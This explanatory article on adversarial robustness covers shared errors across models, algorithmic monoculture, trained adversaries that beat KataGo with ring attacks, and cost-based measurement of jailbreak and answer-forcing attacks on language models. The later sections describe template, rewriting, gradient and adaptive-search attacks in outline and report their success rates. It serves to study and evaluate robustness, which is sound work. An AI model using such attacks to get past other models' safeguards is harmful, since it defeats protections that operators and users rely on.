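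Measured accuracy under attack also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for errors. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested leaderboard models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with both AutoAttack and a single 100-step search. Eleven of these models scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher under the single search, so using it alone would have overstated their robustness. The gap can be larger for new defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the researchers who introduced AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models and often found that the original evaluations had overstated accuracy by more than 10 points.

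A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes a large change to a few pixels or shifts the colours. *Auto-ART* describes a study that tested 16 robust models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Judged by the worst result across all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

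## Errors that different models share

An attacker who finds an error in one model may be able to exploit it in others. If so, the attacker can search for errors in a model that anyone can download, then use them against a company's private system. Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Both problems depend on how often two models are wrong about the same inputs.

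### Measuring shared errors

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. It misleads when the models are accurate, because they agree most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two 90% accurate models with unrelated errors still agree on at least 81% of questions. Suppose three pairs of models each answer 1,000 questions:

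| | Accuracy of each model | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Error correlation | Chance that one model's error is also the other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 90% | 810 | 10 | 82% | 82% | 0 | 10% |
| Pair 2 | 90% | 860 | 60 | 92% | 82% | 0.56 | 60% |
| Pair 3 | 60% | 500 | 300 | 80% | 52% | 0.58 | 75% |

Pair 1 agrees more often than pair 3, yet its errors are unrelated, while most of pair 3's errors coincide. To calculate the error correlation, a tester writes 1 for each question a model gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right, then takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two models' lists. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image classifiers with people, uses Cohen's kappa instead:

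κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Pair 2 has a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.56. Kappa equals the error correlation when the two models are equally accurate.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that links the correlation ρ to joint errors. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

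P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model is wrong on 10% of inputs and another on 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of inputs when their errors are independent, and on 5% when the first model shares all of the second's errors. If both models have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that one is wrong on an input the other gets wrong is p + ρ(1 − p).

Both kappa and the correlation count two different wrong answers as a shared error. That is adequate for an attacker who can use any mistake, but an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer needs models that choose the same one. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA, which has the same form as kappa but measures agreement on the answer itself. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near-tie counts as partial agreement.

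These measures usually require an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without one, using pairs of contradictory claims such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". At least one claim in each pair is false, so if two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method gives only a minimum count. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those, the tester can detect only 6 of the 10 shared errors.

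### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. Two are from public leaderboards. Hugging Face's contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the one from Stanford's HELM project contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042. The researchers created the third by having 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

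Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options per question, chance would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them.

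When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also agreed more. After allowing for these traits, pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more on HELM. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

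Faulty answer keys could explain some of the errors that models share. If the key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer will both be marked wrong, which looks like a shared error. Such questions make up a growing fraction of apparent errors as models improve.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that it can make decisions worse even if nobody attacks the algorithm. In their model, two firms hire one after the other, in random order, from the same list of candidates. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's second choice. If the second firm has its own equally accurate ranking, it usually does better, because its first choice may still be available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two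 plausible conditions on the rankings, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than human evaluators and benefits each firm that uses it, whatever the other firm does, even though both firms would hire better people if neither used it.

Shared errors can also harm job applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

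*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a shared algorithm can combine many independent estimates instead of relying on one. In the paper's simulations, firms that shared such an algorithm made better hires than firms that used separate algorithms. However, an attacker could exploit any error that survives the combination against every firm that shares the algorithm.

### Choosing a baseline for agreement

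To say that models agree too much, someone has to decide how much agreement to expect. The expected pattern is a null model. Kim and colleagues' null model has each wrong model pick at random among the wrong options, while Goel and colleagues' depends only on how accurate the two models are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that both leave out the difficulty of the questions. (Nikhil Garg is a co-author of both this paper and the leaderboard study.)

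Suppose two models answer 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. Both always get the easy ones right, and each gets a hard one wrong 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each model is then wrong on 20% of all questions, and both are wrong on about 80 of the 1,000. A null model based only on accuracy predicts 40 (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000), so the errors appear to have a correlation of 0.25. A null model that also accounts for difficulty predicts all 80, leaving no excess.

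Jo and colleagues made this change with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then measured the correlation in what was left unexplained. On data from the same two leaderboards, it was much smaller than under the earlier null models, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

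This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The method learns which questions are hard from the models' own mistakes, so it can treat a shared blind spot as a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated. Correlations appeared as they added models from other companies, which could answer some of the questions OpenAI's models missed. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any pattern of agreement. On Hugging Face, they concluded that some monoculture exists, because the models clustered more by developer and family than by skill. They couldn't settle the question for HELM.

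Measuring difficulty without using the models avoids this circularity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured each question's difficulty by how much the 100 people who had labelled it disagreed. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A majority vote of nine language models was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when measured on a finer scale. But questions that divide people may not be the ones hard for models.

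For an attacker, the cause of a shared error often makes no difference. In the example with easy and hard questions, someone who finds a question that one model gets wrong can expect the other to fail on it 40% of the time, twice its overall error rate. The cause matters more to a defender deciding whether to buy a different model. A model with different training may avoid errors that come from a shared blind spot, but it will probably also get wrong the questions that are hard for every model.

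### The effective number of independent voters

Averaging the answers of several agents reduces error less when their errors are correlated. If N agents' errors each have variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Independent agents would bring it down to v/N. The effective number of voters is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance:

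N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent agents. Adding more agents can't raise this number above 1/0.68, or about 1.5.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this correlation in four small language models. They also ran a market in which ten copies of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong option. Each copy started with 100 dollars and bought an answer when its confidence in that answer was higher than the market price.

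The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The market's accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40. Outside the market, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Some of the correlation may be due to TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions that different models can learn from the same texts.

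Copies of one model differ mainly in their random choices, so the correlation between their errors also indicates how far errors repeat from run to run. The correlation would be 1 for copies of model A, which always fails the same questions, and 0 for copies of model B, whose errors are random. Begin and colleagues found that preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers people or other models preferred, made errors more consistent. In one 70-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1% and the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75.

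*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that a majority vote can be more accurate than the effective number of voters suggests, because that number describes the variance of an average. Suppose many agents are each right 70% of the time. On half of the questions, chosen at random, they all copy one agent's answer, and on the other half they answer independently. The correlation is 0.5, so the effective number is at most two. But the majority is right 70% of the time when the agents copy and almost always when they answer independently, so it is right about 85% of the time overall, compared with 78% for three fully independent voters.

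### Shared errors in AI and human forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether language models make the same forecasting errors, and whether people who consult them pick up those errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77.

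That figure is weaker evidence of shared error than it seems, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing could pick numbers independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half of the questions resolve to yes, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if those researchers measured errors in the same way. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared error.

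Spiro checked whether these errors had spread to people by looking at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but they also moved towards the true outcome. After allowing for that, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real influence. Metaculus users also forecast much better than the models, so they have little reason to copy them.

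### What an attacker gains from shared errors

When models share errors, an attacker who finds an error in one model can often use it against others without a new search. Suppose an attacker finds an input that one model gets wrong, and ten companies use ten other models. If every model has a 5% error rate and each of the ten models' errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first model's, the input will work on each with probability 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.43, or on about four of the ten on average. If the errors were independent, the chance that the input works on at least one of the ten would be about 40%. The attacker may not need to choose a target in advance, as when several models invent the same name for a software package that doesn't exist.

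Second opinions and majority votes also become less reliable. Kohli's nine models came from seven families, but their average correlation of 0.39 made them worth only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Even unanimous votes were wrong about 9% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

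Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how a larger group will fail. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, all three get the first question right, and a different pair gets each of the other questions wrong. In the second case, all three get the first question wrong, and a different model gets each of the other questions wrong. In both cases, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair fails together on one, so the correlations are all zero. But a majority vote fails on three questions in the first case and on one in the second, and only the second case has a question that all three models get wrong.

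*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%, so the models shared more failures than those correlations implied. No system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, could score above 94.8% on the 330 problems.

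Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. With one type of classifier, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they came from different families. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for measured diversity gave slightly fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the reduction was about 0.9 per 100 questions.

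### Why an attack may not transfer

These correlations come from ordinary questions, which an attacker can send to any model unchanged. They may not hold for altered inputs, which the attacker has adjusted to cross one model's decision boundary. Two image classifiers could make exactly the same mistakes on a set of test photographs and still respond differently to altered photographs. Nakkiran's attacks are an extreme case, since they nearly always fooled their target but almost never fooled a freshly trained network.

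Many attacks transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model also works on others. *Almost for Free* (2026) reports that image filters designed to fool one classifier also fooled the others tested. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended heavily on the pair of detectors. One attack transferred better between detectors with the same underlying network design, and another between detectors with similar pretraining and training data. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the attacker developed the attack on the wrong model. A tester should prepare attacks on several models and count an input as vulnerable if any of them works.

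An attack on a network's internal numbers can fail to transfer even to a second network that gives the same output for every input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network rotates the internal numbers and adjusts the weights to compensate, so its outputs are identical and any change to x has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal numbers, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the inverse of the rotation.

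If the rotation is random, the second change is equally likely to help or hinder the attacker. The attack that works best on the first network typically has an effect on the second that is only about √(2/(πH)) as large, or 3.5% with H = 512 internal numbers. Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks on the images worked about as well on new classifiers as on those used to design them, or slightly worse, while attacks on the internal numbers rarely transferred.

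### Training models that fail separately

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether someone with a single dataset can train k accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. Let q be the probability that a model trained on a random dataset gets a particular input wrong. If each model has its own independent dataset, all k fail on that input with probability qᵏ, which is one in 8,000 for three models when q = 5%.

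With one dataset for all the models, the result depends on why they fail. If a failure comes from random choices made during training, training again with new choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods whose answer to an input rarely changes when the data change but the random choices stay the same. Let s be the maximum probability that it does change between two random datasets. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √s of datasets, the probability that all k models fail is at most

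(2q + √s)ᵏ

With q = 5%, s = 0.0001 and three models, the bound is 0.11³, or about 0.13%, for at least 99% of datasets. The amount of data needed for this kind of stability grows at least roughly as 1/s², so Cohen and colleagues recommend giving each model a separate part of a larger dataset unless the owner needs the stability for another reason. Even when the total amount of data is fixed, two models trained on separate halves can have a lower guaranteed rate of joint error than one model trained on everything and used twice. That result assumes that some classifier of the chosen type makes no errors.

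If a failure comes from a gap in the data, retraining on the same data doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the probability of joint failure to γ requires enlarging the dataset by a factor that grows with log(1/γ), no matter how many models the owner trains. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn to approve only by seeing an example. A random dataset of 1,000 applicants has no such example 37% of the time, and every lender that trains on it may then reject the whole group. With 5,000 applicants, the chance that the group is missing falls to 0.7%.

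## Measuring weakness by training or searching for an opponent

A test set reveals only the errors that its inputs trigger. A tester can train a program to beat a particular system, or search for inputs that defeat it, to find out what a determined adversary could gain. The idea comes from game theory, which defines the adversary's gain exactly.

### Game exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player wins what the other loses. The value of the game is the average result when both sides play perfectly. A best response to a fixed strategy is a strategy that gains the most against it. The fixed strategy's exploitability is how much that gain exceeds the value of the game.

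Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and the loser of each game pays the winner 1, an opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, gaining an average of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 per game. Always playing rock gains 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and always playing scissors gains 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. Mixing the three only averages these results, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.10. After 1,000 games, the opponent can expect to be about 100 ahead, even without being able to predict any single move.

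If the player chooses each move a third of the time, every reply wins a third of the games and loses a third, so no opponent gains anything. This is an equilibrium strategy, which in any two-player zero-sum game guarantees its player at least the value of the game against every opponent. Since one side's winnings are the other's losses, no opponent can do better against it than the value of the game allows.

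An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it doesn't necessarily exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, random play only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Match results can therefore hide a large weakness. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) matched a near-equilibrium strategy for Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, against a weak learned player. The near-equilibrium strategy won only about 30% of what a best response would have won.

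To compute an exact best response, a program must work back from every possible ending of the game to every decision that could lead there. This takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker. It is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for no-limit hold'em (about 10¹⁶⁰) or Go (about 10¹⁷⁰).

Even an exact measure of exploitability would be of little use for a chess or Go program that always plays the same move in the same position. If any sequence of moves beats it, the best response wins every time, so a strong program with one obscure flaw is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the flaw.

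### Training an opponent against a frozen target

The method first freezes the target so that its strategy no longer changes. For the opponent, the game then becomes a problem with fixed rules, which a program can learn to solve by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

The opponent has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, it searches ahead through possible continuations. It predicts the replies using the target's own strategy, whereas an ordinary game program assumes that the other side will play well. The trained opponent can so aim for positions that the target handles badly, even if a competent player would handle them easily. In card games, it samples possible hands for the target according to how well they fit the target's play so far, without looking at the actual cards.

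After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to predict the results and the moves that the search selected. When training ends, the tester plays the opponent against the target and reports the opponent's average gain. This gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response does at least as well and may do much better.

Timbers and colleagues tested their learned opponent in small games where they could calculate the exact answer, and it found between 86% and nearly 100% of the possible gain. In a simplified no-limit poker game, it found 99% of the possible gain against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against one who always calls. An older method that relies on hand-written poker knowledge found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one who always calls. A tester who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated how exploitable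 one of the two players was.

The method can also fail completely. In chess, the opponent beat an early version of a program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, but not versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent never won a first game against those versions, so it had nothing to learn from. Yet the chess program was far from perfect, since it couldn't beat the standard chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

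In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) froze a program at different stages of its training and trained new opponents against each version to track its progress at Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In the three-player game, the opponents' gain fell from about 1.0 per round against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones, out of a maximum of 2. A larger opponent network did no better, which makes it less likely that the opponents were too small to exploit the program further. In the two-player game, a trained opponent won 12 dollars per 100 hands against the program, while elite human players won 4, with a standard error of 10.

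### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-known use of a trained opponent is against KataGo, the strongest Go program open to the public. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first version 2022). They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The opponents started as random networks that would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so they trained first against early, weak versions and then against stronger ones.

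Training the first opponent took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. It got KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game while ahead under the computer scoring rules. The Go opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained against a different program had also exploited the scoring at the end of the game.

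Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The opponent then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule created a new weakness, because in some positions any move loses stones and the right choice is to pass. Another opponent learned to set up such positions.

They then trained a new opponent against the patched KataGo, using 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a much deeper flaw. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the threat until one move before the capture.

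Searching further ahead makes KataGo harder to beat, but the opponent still wins most games. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. In matches of 50 games, the opponent won 82% at a million positions per move and 72% at 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and let it examine a billion positions in each, but it still chose a losing move every time.

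The opponent is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is evidence that the opponent exploits a particular weakness in KataGo, since a program that simply played better Go than KataGo would beat amateurs too.

People can exploit the weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the opponent's games and won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones, a head start with which a professional would almost never lose. Without any adaptation, the trained opponent beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero without a computer's help.

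### Repairs and new opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developer added training games that started from positions in which a ring was forming, at first 0.08% of the total. By May 2023, the original opponent could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the repaired version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

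In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair, including later versions of this one. For each, they trained new opponents and recorded how much compute the training took. They define a program's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats it at a given rate. Repeating the program's own training would produce an equally strong opponent that wins half the games, so an opponent is evidence of a weakness only if it takes much less compute to train than that. Testers can only set an upper limit on this robustness, because someone may find a way to train an opponent with less compute.

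| Target | Positions examined per move | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, relative to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before repairs, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same version, different attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
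| Same version, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New network design (vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The first figure is 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo's own training cost to be higher.)

The non-ring attack on the December 2023 version led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating earlier board positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing, which brought one of the opponent's dead groups back to life. The developer added examples of this attack and the latest ring attack to the training games, but a new opponent beat the next version with a larger, longer ring.

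In the nine-round repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent. KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against each new opponent, and its final version beat all the earlier opponents. It still lost to the last opponent and to one that wasn't used in the nine rounds. Humans find the rings in all these attacks very similar and equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle one kind didn't help KataGo against the next.

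The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent won only 4% of games when the repaired KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original attack had quickly extended to deeper search. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this kind of repair might work if there were a way to find varied attacks with less compute.

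The vision transformer tested one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but the transformer program also lost to ring attacks. (The compute used to train its opponent looks high in the table because the transformer itself had little training. The part of the opponent's training directed at the transformer took less compute than training the transformer did.) Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn what a ring is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolution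 with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues call this network more robust but still vulnerable.

People disagree about how many different weaknesses these attacks represent. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the repairs, thought that some of the attacks might work by delaying the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for KataGo to detect. KataGo's developer replied that the attacks on the nine-round version and on the transformer were still ring attacks, and doubted that the particular variant an opponent settles on means much.

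People could apparently still exploit the weakness in 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reported that Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, says people can beat top programs by playing in a deliberately senseless way, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. This was a remark on a livestream, not a match result. Winning by ordinary means is much harder. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, as 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

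Researchers who train opponents for other kinds of program have also found that each defence needs to be tested with an attack trained against it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement-learning agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. Earlier studies often tried far fewer attackers, in some cases only 30, and may have missed the settings that would have broken the defence.

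### Risk as a function of the attacker's effort

Language models have no game value to compare an attacker's gain with, but a tester can freeze a model, adapt an attack to it, and record how often the attack succeeds and how much effort it takes. Most tests of jailbreaking leave out the effort and report only the share of harmful requests that a model answers within a set number of attempts. If the limit is ten, a model that answers on the first attempt gets the same score as one that answers only on the tenth.

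In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure the effort an attack takes in computing operations, so they can compare attacks that work in very different ways. Running a model with N parameters on a text of L tokens, or word fragments, takes roughly 2NL operations. They add up the operations for every model the attack runs, including any model that helps to write the prompts, and stop counting for a request once the attack succeeds. They then plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far against the average number of operations used per request.

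They summarise this risk–compute curve with two numbers: the compute at which the attack has broken half of the requests, and the average risk gained per unit of compute, which is higher for attacks that succeed with little compute.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three attacks on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps each. One applies ready-made templates, one has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal, and one uses the target model's gradients and therefore needs its weights. The table gives the average compute per request, in trillions of operations, at which each attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

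| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters), before safety training | 9 | 11 | 59 |
| After training on example answers | 52 | not reached | not reached |
| After preference optimisation | 41 | 80 | 521 |
| After reinforcement learning | 26 | 72 | 504 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23 | 39 | 400 |
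| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21 | 31 | not reached |
| Same model with extra safety training | 25 | 45 | 189 |

All three attacks eventually succeeded on every request to the untrained Tulu 3 model, so success rates alone would make them look equally dangerous. But the gradient attack cost over six times as much as the templates. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after the first stage of training, and the later stages lowered the cost of breaking it. Extra safety training for Qwen3 raised the cost of attacks in ordinary language but lowered the cost of the gradient attack. Within that model, costs also varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

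The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one. Most of the increase comes from each step taking about 15 times as much compute, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters. The rest comes from the attack needing more steps. A customer who attacks a hosted model pays the provider per query rather than for compute, so the attacks may rank differently by cost.

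The three attacks were not designed to get around particular defences, and Ehghaghi and colleagues expect that attacks that were would need fewer resources. The curves, like the win rates of the Go opponents, show only what the attacks tried so far can achieve.

Adapting to a model's answers matters a great deal in attacks on the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that campaigns of 50,000 attempts that disguised requests in fixed ways succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Attacks overall, including adaptive ones, succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against its successor Fable 5 and 8.19% against the update Fable 5.1. The last increase is partly because Fable 5.1 refuses less often. Across all prompts, one adaptive search succeeded 8.75% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5. Among prompts that the models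 answered, the gap was smaller, at 12.1% and 9.7%. Refusals didn't explain why persuasion attacks succeeded more often, so a test of one version can't replace a test of the next.

Developers have also tried the repair used in Go on language models, training a model and an attacker against each other. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), this cut the success rates of two attacks that rewrite requests from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%, and that of a gradient attack from 61.6% to 25.3%. The attacker from the joint training succeeded 55.6% of the time against the original model and 11.3% of the time against the trained one. None of these four tests used a new attacker trained at length against the finished model, the kind that defeated the repaired versions of KataGo.

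### Forcing a chosen wrong answer

A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives any harmful answer, but some attackers need one particular wrong answer. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied such attacks on decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each. Companies use these models to route complaints or decide whether a password found in public code is real. The vendor of one family, JEV, presents the fixed list as a safety feature because the model cannot return anything outside it.

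Birur and colleagues studied an attacker who can only add text to one part of the evidence, such as the complaint, and who sees only the model's answer and probabilities. For each of 240 examples from 16 tasks, they tried to make the model choose each wrong option, which made 990 targets per model. They compared nine fixed templates, each used once, with an adaptive search that rewrote the added text based on how the probabilities changed. They counted successes only on examples the model had originally got right.

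| Model | Accuracy without attack | Chosen wrong answer forced, average template | Chosen wrong answer forced, adaptive search | Examples on which the search could force every wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.14 | 99.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| JEV 1.13 | 98.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 8.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 16.1% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 9.9% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
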